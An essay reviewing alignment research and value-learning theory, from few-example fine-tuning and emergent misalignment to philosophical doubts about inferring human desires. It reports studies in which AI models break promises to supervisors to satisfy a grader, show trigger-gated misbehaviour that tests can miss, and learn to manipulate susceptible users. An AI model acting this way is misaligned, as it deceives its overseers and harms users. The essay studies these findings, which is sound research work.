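Developers can change a pretrained model's behavior with little data. In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues tuned a large model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and human judges rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that tuning mainly teaches it which style to use.

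*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes the idea precise by measuring how short a program can be and still reach a given score on a task. When the program could call on a pretrained model, a few kilobytes were sometimes enough for strong results in mathematics, translation and following instructions. In many cases, though, the program needed megabytes or even gigabytes, until later training made the model's abilities easier to access and cut the length to less than a kilobyte. The tasks also had clear measures of success, which helping a particular smoker does not.

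Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, tested moral conduct more directly. They started with a small model, Mistral 7B, tuned only to be helpful, and trained versions of it on 1,000 examples each. Half of the examples taught helpfulness. The other 500 covered many kinds of harmful request in the broad versions and a single kind, either harassment or illegal acts, in the narrow versions. A much larger model had rewritten the answers to fit one of four constitutions: consequentialist, deontological, virtue-based, or subordinate to humans.

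The narrow versions became significantly safer across a standard set of harmful requests. They also improved in categories that the researchers had filtered out of their training data, such as weapons for the models trained on harassment. They learned the outlook behind their examples too. The model trained on consequentialist answers about one kind of harm endorsed consequentialist statements more than deontological ones. Del Pinal and colleagues explain this with the persona selection model, the hypothesis that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training mostly selects and refines one of them.

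This is the pattern the small-signal argument predicts, but it falls far short of a general ability to serve people's desires, since a model can refuse to help with a weapon without knowing anything about what the person asking wants. The choice of constitution also affected how well the training generalized, and the constitution that did best after broad training did not always do best after narrow training.

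### Narrow bad examples with broad effects

The same sensitivity can also lead to emergent misalignment, in which tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) recounts that Jan Betley, Niels Warncke and colleagues discovered the effect by training models to write code with security flaws. When the training examples contained flawed code only after a trigger, the wider bad behaviour also appeared only after the trigger, so tests without it could miss the problem.

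*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, and the model's rate of misaligned answers to other questions rose from 0% to 40.7%. Its score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The paper then added to the tuned model a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to honesty in the original model. The honesty score rose to 79.4%, well above its original level, but the rate of misaligned answers fell only to 24.2%. The bad examples had evidently changed the model's behavior without erasing its representation of honesty, which is some evidence that a model can have knowledge it doesn't act on.

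*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from a mere loss of willingness to refuse harmful requests. Researchers have produced emergent misalignment in models of many families and sizes, even by training a tiny add-on to the network. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models pretrained on different mixtures of text, one of which included extra material about well-behaved AI. That model behaved better at first, but all four became misaligned after tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) notes that developers can reverse the damage quickly. A small training signal can therefore either instill good conduct or remove it.

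Researchers disagree about why the effects of bad training examples spread, and how far the effects of good ones spread depends on the answer. On the persona account, bad examples strengthen a bad character the model could already play, and a few good ones might likewise select a good character that behaves well nearly everywhere. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer a less hopeful explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how close each test question was to the training examples in the original model's internal representation, and found that closer questions tended to get more harmful answers after tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance grew. They found no single direction of misalignment shared by different models, and concluded that the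 effect differs fundamentally from a change of persona.

If Li and colleagues are right and the same is true of good examples, those examples would also have less influence on situations that are less like them. Five hundred examples about harassment might improve answers about weapons, because both involve refusing a harmful request, but might do little for an agent that manages someone's money. Developers would then need examples from many kinds of situation, even if they needed only a few from each.

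### Teaching one value changes others

Training a model on one value doesn't necessarily change similar-sounding values in the same way. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and found enough existing preference data to train on 49 of them. For each of these, they trained four base models separately, using 4,000 comparisons in which one reply clearly expressed the value better. They also trained versions to imitate model-written examples. They then tested every version on 11,188 scenarios in which two values supported different actions.

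They measured spread as the share of the possible change that training produced. If a model's score for a value rises from a to a′, the measure is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a)

and if the score falls, it is (a′ − a) / a. Suppose training for honesty raises a model's score for fairness from 0.6 to 0.8. The model has closed half the remaining gap, so the measure is 0.5. If the score for kindness falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the measure is −0.5.

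Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these effects before training. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted them, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The similarity between a model's internal activity when applying each value was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45, though the maximum for any such method was about 0.89. This complicates the claim that a short instruction is enough, because developers may know exactly what "be empathetic" means in English and still not know what else will change when they train a model towards it. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which warmer, more empathetic models became more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

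The choice of values also affected how reliably a model kept to them. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each of 64 sets of six values. They then inserted a reply that violated the set into the model's side of a conversation and checked whether the model returned to its values. Models did so more often when the values in the set corresponded to similar internal activity, with a correlation of 0.43. Sets with similar descriptions gave no significant advantage. Models may therefore keep to a few well-matched values more reliably than to the same number of values chosen for their individual appeal.

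### A model that learns to follow its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on knowing and caring. It examines whether models trained by reinforcement learning do what their developers intend or what they believe will be rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. When the two agree, a model's behaviour doesn't show which one it is following.

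The researchers separated them by changing what the model believed. They tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts according to which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. If R is how often a copy uses a given style, the researchers calculated

gap = logit R(grader wants it, users don't) − logit R(users want it, grader doesn't)

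where logit R is the natural logarithm of R / (1 − R). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Setting the two against each other was essential. When only the grader's preference was in the documents, a model might adopt the style because it inferred that users wanted it too.

They first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, though it did less well with a model trained to please users. They then applied it to four stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, models from later stages sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law used as a control. When the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, the balance between them changed comparatively little.

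A further test replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool it needed to finish its task. A late-stage copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, while leadership wanted honesty, broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% when those beliefs were reversed. For an early-stage model, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap on the logarithmic scale therefore grew from about 0.7 in the early-stage model to 4.2 in the late-stage one. In one transcript that the researchers selected, the late-stage model recalled that leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would want the tests to pass, then made the promise and broke it.

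That model had the relevant knowledge and acted on something else, much as Yudkowsky's distinction allows. But the early-stage model was much less sensitive to the grader, so the result doesn't suggest that pretraining caused this. It fits the view that heavy reinforcement learning teaches models to track their scores, which gives developers a reason to prefer small signals where they can. The evidence is limited because the rise was mixed on two of the four main coding tests, and OpenAI had not given these versions the safety training that a released model receives. Still, Højmark and colleagues doubt that a wider range of training examples would remove the tendency, since a model that correctly anticipates its grader earns the same reward as one that shares its developers' aims.

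### Separating knowledge from pursuit

To settle whether a small signal is enough, researchers would need a similar test for desires that matter to people. Suppose an assistant orders groceries for members of an invented stop-smoking programme. One copy could learn from documents that members who ask for cigarettes late at night want the order held until morning, but that the grader rewards immediate delivery. Another copy could learn the reverse, that members want immediate delivery and the grader rewards delay. An assistant that pursues the members' desires would hold the order in the first case and deliver at once in the second, while one that pursues its score would do the opposite.

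The researchers would have to instil these beliefs through training rather than in the prompt, because Højmark and colleagues found that when a prompt explicitly described a conflict between graders and users, models sometimes recognised a test and sided with the users for that reason. The researchers would also have to check that the assistant recalled what members want while acting, since an assistant that forgets this behaves just like one that doesn't care. In early experiments, models could state an implanted belief when asked but often failed to bring it up during a task.

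A single good result would show little about robustness, so researchers would repeat the test at successive stages of training, in unfamiliar situations, and with copies that believe nobody will ever score or correct them. If assistants tuned on a few hundred good examples kept following people's desires as they became more capable, Barnett's optimism about models identifying human values would extend to their pursuing those values. But better knowledge of people's desires would not prevent failure if the assistants increasingly followed the grader, or something else that had coincided with those desires in training.

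## The objection that people have no fixed set of desires

The grocery test assumes that each member of the stop-smoking programme has a definite wish about late-night cigarettes for the assistant to follow. Sceptics doubt this, and Alexey Turchin, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, goes furthest by arguing that "human values" do not exist as such. Value learning needs a stable, finite set of facts about what motivates people, but Turchin thinks that talk of values is only a useful way of describing people. If he is right, people have no definite values for a machine to find, however much data it has.

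### Several systems behind one choice

Some support for this view comes from neuroscience. *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (Muehlhauser, 2012) adds a third valuation system, the Pavlovian system, to the habit and goal-directed systems that Muehlhauser and Helm describe. All three influence the final choice. The habit system stores a value for an action rather than for its result, so an animal that has learned to press a lever for cheese may keep pressing after someone poisons the cheese. The Pavlovian system produces built-in approach and avoidance. In one experiment, food receded when animals approached it and came closer when they backed away, yet they kept approaching.

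Muehlhauser hoped this would make coherent extrapolated volition easier, because people might, on reflection, reject the habit and Pavlovian systems and keep only the goal-directed system, a planner with something like a utility function. Yudkowsky was suspicious of such a convenient answer and imagined someone objecting, "Love and friendship were actually in the other two!" A commenter asked where the planner gets its ultimate goals. Another later suggested that these goals start from the simple rewards of the Pavlovian system, in which case a planner without that system would have no goals.

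Wanting something also differs from liking it, and the two involve distinct brain processes. One commenter imagined a woman named Kelly, who can't stop thinking about pickle milkshakes but would find one disgusting. A helper could warn her, change her sense of taste, remove the craving, or let her buy one and learn from it. Her craving doesn't determine which of these she would want.

These findings show that a choice can be a poor guide to what someone wants, but they don't show that people have no fixed desires. Muehlhauser quoted the neuroscientist Peter Dayan's point that the three systems could make different choices even if they shared a single utility function, because two of them use shortcuts. Muehlhauser also conceded that nobody knew how the brain combines the three systems, or whether the planner has a coherent utility function.

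Framing effects are harder to explain away. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the certain option was described as "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it over a gamble with the same average result. Only 22% of a second group chose it when it was described as "400 people will die". Both descriptions refer to the same outcome, so any utility function over outcomes has to score them equally. But with β set to 1, the noisy-rationality formula makes the certain option worth about 0.9 more than the gamble in the first group and about 1.3 less in the second. Collecting more answers would make each estimate more precise but wouldn't reconcile them.

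### Values as emotionally charged concepts

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) considers inconsistent choices a less serious problem than the way economists model preferences. They treat a preference as a black box that takes in a situation and returns a choice, which leaves out the reasons for the choice. In one experiment, children could point to a tray of five treats or a tray of two, knowing that they would get the tray they didn't point to. Three-year-olds often pointed to the five and got the two. A model based only on their choices would represent them as preferring fewer treats.

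The reasons behind people's desires also matter when the world changes. American law once held that landowners controlled everything above their land. When aircraft arrived, every flight would have trespassed on countless properties under this rule. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. A record of landowners' earlier preferences would have favoured banning the flights. One has to know why landowners wanted control of their land to see that they lost little by allowing the flights.

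Sotala's alternative starts from the difference between reward and value in reinforcement learning. A reward is what an agent receives now, while a value function estimates the future rewards from a situation. Suppose a smoker gets a reward of 10 from an evening on the balcony with her friends, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. Climbing the stairs to the balcony, one step earlier, has a value of 9, and reading the invitation, a step before that, has a value of 8.1.

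Sotala proposes that the brain groups situations that lead to similar rewards under one concept, and stores the value of those situations partly as a feeling attached to the concept. On this view, human values are mental representations whose emotional charge encodes the brain's value function. The charge depends on circumstances. For example, rats normally dislike intense salt, but when they are short of salt they want it even before they have tasted it in that state. The charge can also spread, as when someone who was attacked on a street comes to fear walking there. Some concepts keep their charge after the original reward has gone, and people value these for their own sake. If the smoker quits, she may still love evenings on the balcony, while her lighter loses its appeal.

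A machine using Sotala's definition would first look for a person's sources of reward, then map her concepts and the feelings attached to them. It could use the map to rank outcomes, including ones she had never experienced. If two feelings conflicted, it would predict which side would feel right to her after she had considered both. Settling the conflict might weaken the feelings on the losing side, so the order in which she faced her dilemmas could change her eventual values. The definition therefore specifies something a machine can measure, but it doesn't guarantee a single final set of values.

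He acknowledges that his proposal isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions, leaves out less emotional kinds of moral reasoning, and doesn't fully explain why people act against desires they endorse. He gives liking more weight than wanting because of an intuition that liking matters more. The proposal is best read as suggesting that researchers collect evidence about people's feelings and what causes them, as well as about their choices.

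### Norms for a role instead of preferences

A broader attack comes from Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, who reject four common assumptions:

1. People's behaviour roughly maximises a utility function that represents their preferences.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI by that standard.
3. Aligning an AI with one person means satisfying that person's preferences.
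4. Aligning an AI with many people means satisfying their combined preferences.

Against the first, they argue that some preferences are incomplete. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither, without finding them equally good. If they were equal, a slightly higher income in one country would decide the choice, but it may well not. A utility function can't represent this, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

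Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think people construct their preferences from their values and reasons. In their model, a person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as freedom and security. She then weighs these standards against each other, as far as she can in that context, and decides. A record of only the decision leaves out the standards, which the person would need again in an unfamiliar situation.

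Defenders of the second assumption argue that anyone without a complete ranking can be exploited. Suppose a woman can't rank a job in Lisbon against one in Oslo, but would always take more pay for the same job. She might swap a well-paid Lisbon job for the Oslo one, then swap that for a Lisbon job that pays less than the first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that she can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She can follow that rule without ranking Lisbon against Oslo, so rationality alone doesn't require a utility function.

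They still accept reward functions for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade cost against quality or time against comfort. For broader systems, they propose aligning an AI with norms suited to its role. A good general assistant would admit when it is unsure what someone wants, help with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer, leave people free to change their values, and refuse to harm others. When a system affects many people, those people should negotiate its norms.

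In their view, developers already do something close to this. Annotators who compare two replies for helpfulness or harmlessness judge how well each meets a standard, which may differ from what they would want for themselves. Their preferences are then evidence about values and norms, and the norms are the target.

This approach avoids having to combine everything a person cares about into one score, but it still requires a model of her desires. An assistant can't respect the smoker's values without some idea of what they are, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that it must still learn each user's preferences. The AI also needs norms to follow. Where people haven't agreed on any, it could follow those they would hypothetically agree on, but predicting these raises some of the same difficulties as predicting what people would want on reflection.

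### When an AI can change what people want

Even a complete and consistent set of desires may change over time. Some changes are easy to handle. If the smoker changes her mind because she learns a fact, an AI can aim at what she would want once informed. But people's desires also drift, or change when they take up a new way of life or adapt to poor conditions, and then the later self is not necessarily better informed. The problem becomes harder when the AI causes the change.

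*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) represents each of a person's possible states of mind by its own reward function. The AI's actions can then change both the world and the function that scores later actions. In the paper's main example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first rates being shown one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one at +100.

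Suppose doing nothing scores 0, and the recommender acts ten times, showing Bob a conspiracy theory each time. If Bob rates each action as it happens, the total is −100 + 9 × 100, or 800. The original Bob would give the same ten actions a total of −1,000, and the final Bob would give them +1,000. A recommender trained on his reactions in the moment breaks even after two actions and has a positive total from the third onwards. It has raised its score by changing Bob into someone who is easier to satisfy and who sincerely approves of what it shows him.

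Designers can't settle the matter by asking Bob what he wants, because his answer depends on when they ask. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose ratings count, and find a serious drawback in each:

| Whose ratings count | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI can gain by making people easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Any influence pays if it ends in approval |
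| The person at the start | The AI may lock in early views |
| The person as they would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help them develop better values than they would have reached alone |
| The person at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, with the AI looking one step ahead | Some harmful influence, such as clickbait, pays at once |
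| One version that the designers consider correct | The designers have to justify their choice |
| Every version the person could become, each with a veto | Often only inaction passes |

Hibbard's use of present ratings follows the third rule, which would protect the original Bob. But if designers first measured Bob's preferences after his conversion, the same rule would keep him a conspiracy theorist, even if he later began to have doubts. The rule can also harm someone whose first wishes nobody manipulated. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him. He becomes a poet and hates the life, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his original self would approve.

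Carroll and colleagues count coherent extrapolated volition under the seventh rule, because it gives one idealised version of a person authority over the rest. Under the eighth rule, which is their own proposal, the AI may follow a plan only if every version of the person it could bring about rates the plan at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. Among the plans that pass, it chooses one that no other plan can beat in some versions' ratings without doing worse in others'. This rule would protect both versions of Bob, but in his case the only plan that passes is to do nothing.

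The same ratings can seem harmless in a different story. If the example involved piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories, and Bob dreaded them at first but later loved them, many people would want the AI to persist. Designers therefore can't tell from the ratings alone which changes are legitimate. They also need to know how a change came about and have a view on which kinds of influence are acceptable.

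These examples are deliberately simple, and Carroll and colleagues did not test them on people. But the incentive they describe does appear in trained systems. Language models that Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained on simulated users learned to manipulate the susceptible ones. Because the examples assume that the designers already know the exact reward function of every version of a person, better data about Bob's desires would not resolve the conflict between his two selves.

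### How researchers define values

Alignment research often leaves these questions open. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, yet 90% treated values as measurable. They also found that 82% used preferences in place of values, 87% used some form of utility maximisation, and 53% treated values as static.

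Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Two annotators labelled each paper, and they agreed 89% of the time on whether a paper treated values as measurable, but only 51% of the time on whether it treated them as static or changing. The sample also leans towards preference learning, because it includes only papers that cite at least one of four well-known works on training AI with human feedback. The review is therefore good evidence about one influential line of research but weaker evidence about the field as a whole. It also ends in 2024, before Anthropic published its long explanation of the values it wants Claude to have.

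Researchers can sometimes do without a definition. People built useful thermometers long before anyone could define temperature, and according to one paper in the review, researchers could avoid catastrophic outcomes without first solving the philosophy of human values. But thermometers were useful because different instruments roughly agreed. When people were asked about the same 600 lives in two different ways, the majority's answer reversed, so researchers who measure preferences need some reason to think they are measuring the same thing each time.

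Smart and colleagues would look for values in social life. They draw on the anthropologist David Graeber, who described value as the way people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves, in a form their society recognises. On this view, a record of the smoker's purchases would leave out much of what matters, such as what sharing a cigarette means to her and her friends. A model would need evidence about her relationships and customs, which pairwise comparisons rarely contain.

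### Partial rankings and rules for change

Defenders of value learning can accept much of this objection and still build a useful model. For example, they can treat some apparent irrationality as the result of limited time and attention, and give more weight to choices people make after careful thought. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves suggest this approach, which would let a machine infer goals from mistakes and failed plans without assuming that people usually choose well.

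A model can also leave some options unranked. Suppose an assistant gives each option a range of values, because the smoker's preferences vary with her mood and how she looks at the question. Holding her cigarette order until morning is worth between 2 and 6, delivering it now between −5 and 4, and telling her employer about it between −10 and −8. The assistant can rule out telling her employer, because that option's highest value is below the lowest value of either alternative. The other two ranges overlap, so it leaves the choice to her.

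This is a good answer to the claim that an AI needs a complete utility function before it can act on what people want. It works best for avoiding outcomes that a person would reject in any mood, and less well for everyday help. The smoker's answer still depends on when the assistant asks her. Waiting for her to decide also delays the order, so the assistant can't avoid affecting the result.

A definition of what people want can include rules for how those wants may change. Yudkowsky's procedure gives weight to the kind of person someone wishes to become, so an AI could help the smoker lose her craving. Sotala would have the AI judge all its plans, including any plan to change a person, by that person's present values. It may not rewrite someone's brain to make them easier to please if they would object.

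Requiring people's present approval is a useful safeguard, but an AI can still influence what they approve of. After his conversion, Bob would approve of more conspiracy theories. A person might also approve each of a hundred small changes and end up with values she would have rejected at the start. Sotala even allows an AI to nudge people towards whichever values are easiest to satisfy, provided this is acceptable under their existing values. Their consent makes this better than what the recommender does to Bob, but only if the AI didn't shape the values that led them to consent.

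Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* reports Russell's complaint that an essay asking which human values AI should follow had set up a strawman of alignment. In his own programme, the machine starts out uncertain and learns from people, so nobody has to write down a finished list of values. This answers critics who assume that such a list is necessary. But it doesn't tell the machine which of a person's successive selves to serve, as the 2024 paper Russell co-wrote with Carroll makes clear.

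Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves. If the smoker asks for her cigarettes back from a friend who agreed to keep them, the friend can consider how upset she is, what she said before, and whether she will be grateful tomorrow. An AI could learn from many such cases, though a friend has less power than an AI to change what the smoker wants, and no training process that rewards changing it.

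## Whether data about people can settle what they want

An AI could study thousands of cases like that of the friend with the cigarettes, but more cases help only if they fit one account of what people want better than they fit others. Identifiability is the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one account. For human desires, the answer depends on whether the data are labelled examples, records of behaviour, comparisons between options or people's own statements.

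### The dispute about smiles

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued that laws for robots are too ambiguous to work, and that machines need emotions to guide what they learn. He proposed that engineers train a machine to recognise happy faces, voices and gestures, then hard-wire the learned recogniser into more intelligent machines as their basic values. He also wanted those machines to value people's predicted future happiness, health and wealth. He warned against maximising average happiness, because the deaths of unhappy people could raise the average.

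In a 2006 draft chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard called this scenario contradictory because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as someone wants. Any program can detect that two photographs have different pixels, but nothing in the pixels marks either photograph as a good example. Suppose a machine learns from three pictures of smiles, labelled positive, and several pictures of frowns, cats, boats and cars, labelled negative, and later comes across a molecular smiley face. A rule that groups this with the smiles and a rule that doesn't can both fit every label the machine has seen.

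The number of such rules grows very quickly with the number of pixels. If a picture has only three pixels, each black or white, there are 2^3, or 8, possible pictures and 2^8, or 256, rules for sorting them into smiles and non-smiles. After someone labels five of the pictures, eight rules still fit, because each of the other three pictures could be a smile or a non-smile. At 256 by 256 pixels, there are 2^65,536 possible pictures, so people can label only a tiny fraction of them. The learner has to choose among the remaining rules by some built-in preference, known as its inductive bias.

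More intelligence doesn't guarantee the right preference. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) reversed the story of the tank detector that learned to recognise the weather instead. Someone who wanted a weather detector could have supplied the same photographs with the same labels and been dismayed to get a tank detector.

Hibbard (2006), in his email *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that people broadly agree on how to classify things, and that an intelligent machine would learn their consensus if it was rewarded for agreeing with them. He had already given up hard-wired recognition. In a 2004 design, which he described in an earlier email (Hibbard, 2006), one set of processes keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness and is rewarded when people agree with it, while another set learns how to make those people happy. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would recur, because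 the machine would now need the right concept of agreement, and tiny speakers playing "Yes! Good job!" might fit its examples as well as people do.

People may also have no consensus for a machine to learn. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support led to a long court battle. A machine trained on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not learn whether ending that support was murder, because nobody labelling the pictures would have had to consider such a case.

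Critics have called the smiley faces a caricature of Hibbard's proposal, with some justification. Hibbard wanted machines to use several kinds of evidence, and a competent recogniser of happiness would probably reject a molecular smiley face. Learning from examples has also worked better than Yudkowsky expected. He dismissed the idea of training a neural network to play chess using winning and losing moves. In 2016, DeepMind reported that a network in its AlphaGo system, trained on expert games and then by playing itself, beat a strong Go program in 85% of games without searching ahead.

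But Yudkowsky's general point doesn't depend on smiley faces. A recogniser that rejects every fake its designers thought of may still accept one they didn't. Even a perfect smile detector would be a bad target, since a machine could fix people's real faces in permanent smiles.

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted that the machine could earn more reward by changing people so that they were easier to satisfy. Soares cites this note as Hibbard's admission of the flaw about fake happiness, but that is a different error. Hibbard still considered the smiley-face argument mistaken, and said that his admission had made it moot.

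### What people care about but can't observe

As the example of the lifelike dolls showed, a learner can't work out from labelled pictures of happy people whether it matters that they have brains. Soares suggests that a safe learner would notice such gaps and ask about them. But it would have to know which gaps matter. Otherwise it might spend weeks asking about wind patterns and elevation, and its programmers might lose interest before it asked about brains. A good model of people could show that they care more about brains than wind, but the designers would then have to make the learner use that model correctly.

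In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place, but the person doesn't notice it in the pictures. In a few other worlds, the pictures include news reports of mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that people want to keep genocides out of the news.

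People care about what happens in the world, but can rank only what they see or infer. Wentworth calls the things they infer latent variables, which include other people's happiness and even trees and cars, since the eyes receive only light. Soares gives the example of an operator whose friend has to go into hiding. The AI could take the friend to safety, or abandon him somewhere dangerous and spend the savings on the operator. If it reports in both cases that the friend is safe, the operator may prefer what he observes in the second case, though the facts would horrify him.

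This gap exists even for a perfectly rational person. Suppose a woman's brother went missing ten years ago, and she wants him to be happy. If nothing she does can affect him, his happiness adds the same amount to the value of each of her options and cancels out when she compares them, so no record of her choices could show how much she cares. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* likewise starts from the observation that people care about much more than their actions can show.

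A person's concepts may also fail to match anything in the AI's model of the world. Soares imagines programmers who train an AI to make diamond, which they measure by counting carbon atoms. If the AI then adopts a model of physics built from protons, neutrons and electrons, it may no longer find any "atoms" to count. A human would recognise a nucleus with six protons as carbon, but nobody has a general method for translating concepts between models. Some concepts have no translation. Wentworth, for example, asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts.

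The AI could ask people to rank its possible actions instead of pictures. That would work if they could foresee the consequences and had the right concepts, but someone from before modern science could hardly judge a plan involving genetic engineering. A commenter on Wentworth's essay suggested using people's own standards to decide how to translate their concepts. People have often discovered that something they valued doesn't exist, and an AI could learn which ways of coping with this they endorse. But the AI would have to learn those standards from people too, so the method still needs a starting point.

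### Four explanations of one cigarette

A label at least marks an outcome as good or bad, while a record of behaviour contains no such marks. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes all the person's skill, mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the result:

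behaviour = p(R)

Suppose the smoker can smoke or abstain this evening, and she smokes. At least four pairs of rewards and planners fit:

| Reward for smoking | Reward for abstaining | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Chooses the highest reward |
| −1 | 0 | Chooses the lowest reward |
| 0 | 0 | Smokes whatever the rewards are |
| 0 | 1 | Usually chooses the highest reward, but gives in to cravings at night |

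All four pairs predict the cigarette, but they imply different ways to help her. An AI that maximised the first reward function would bring her cigarettes. With the second or fourth, it would keep cigarettes away from her, and with the third it would have no reason to do anything. The second pair would be harmful if applied to the rest of her life, because the AI would prevent her from eating on the grounds that she eats every day.

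Even a complete record of what a person would do in every possible situation wouldn't remove the ambiguity. If the reward is 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for everything else, a planner that chooses the highest reward reproduces the record. If we reverse the sign of every reward, a planner that chooses the lowest reward also reproduces it. A planner that repeats the record and ignores rewards fits the record with any reward function, so the record can't rule out any of them.

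Mindermann and Armstrong assume the observer already knows a person's behaviour perfectly, so there is nothing left to observe. Watching her in more environments can settle some other ambiguities, but not this one.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a bound on how well any method can do in such a case. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same records, but the best action is A in one and B in the other. A method that uses only the records chooses A with the same probability in both. If that probability is 70%, the method is right 70% of the time in the first world and at most 30% of the time in the second. Whatever the probability, the method is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two worlds.

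The losses could be large. Suppose a helper must choose between two actions, and knows only that one has a reward of 1 and the other −1. It may lose 2 compared with the better choice if it commits to either action, but expects to lose only 1 if it tosses a coin. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 2017 proof by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, if any reward function is possible, no strategy can guarantee a loss of less than half the worst possible loss.

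### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

The reversed planner and the planner that ignores rewards seem contrived, so one might hope to exclude them with Occam's razor, which favors simpler explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates it.

Two minus signs, one for the rewards and one for the planner, turn a program for the right pair into a program for the reversed pair, so the two programs have almost the same length. A learner that halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit could still favour one of them, but which one is shorter depends on the programming language. Simplicity therefore gives no principled reason to think that people want what they pursue rather than its opposite.

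The planner that ignores rewards may have an advantage in simplicity. Every pair of planner and reward that fits the person's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, and this pair contains hardly anything else. Even if the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour uses her true desires and biases, the wrong pair can contain that program and use its output only as a list of her actions.

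A realistic pair also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes, and how bad they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A realistic planner would have to include the size of this bias and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. If this made the realistic pair 180 bits longer than the wrong one, a learner that halves the probability for each extra bit would assign the wrong pair 2^180 times the probability of the realistic one.

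The argument about reversed signs is a proof, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. The claim that realistic pairs are longer is a conjecture, because nobody has defined a realistic pair exactly. Mindermann and Armstrong support it with evidence that people's judgements about rationality vary. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviours differently, and even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. If people who see the same behaviour disagree about which parts are mistakes, their judgements must depend on something besides the behaviour.

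Yet people work out each other's desires every day and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about which desires are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Their result rules out learning desires from behaviour alone, but they write that it is "no reason for despair", since a few such assumptions might let a machine learn the rest from data. The result doesn't establish how much help a machine would need.

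### When the model of the person is almost right

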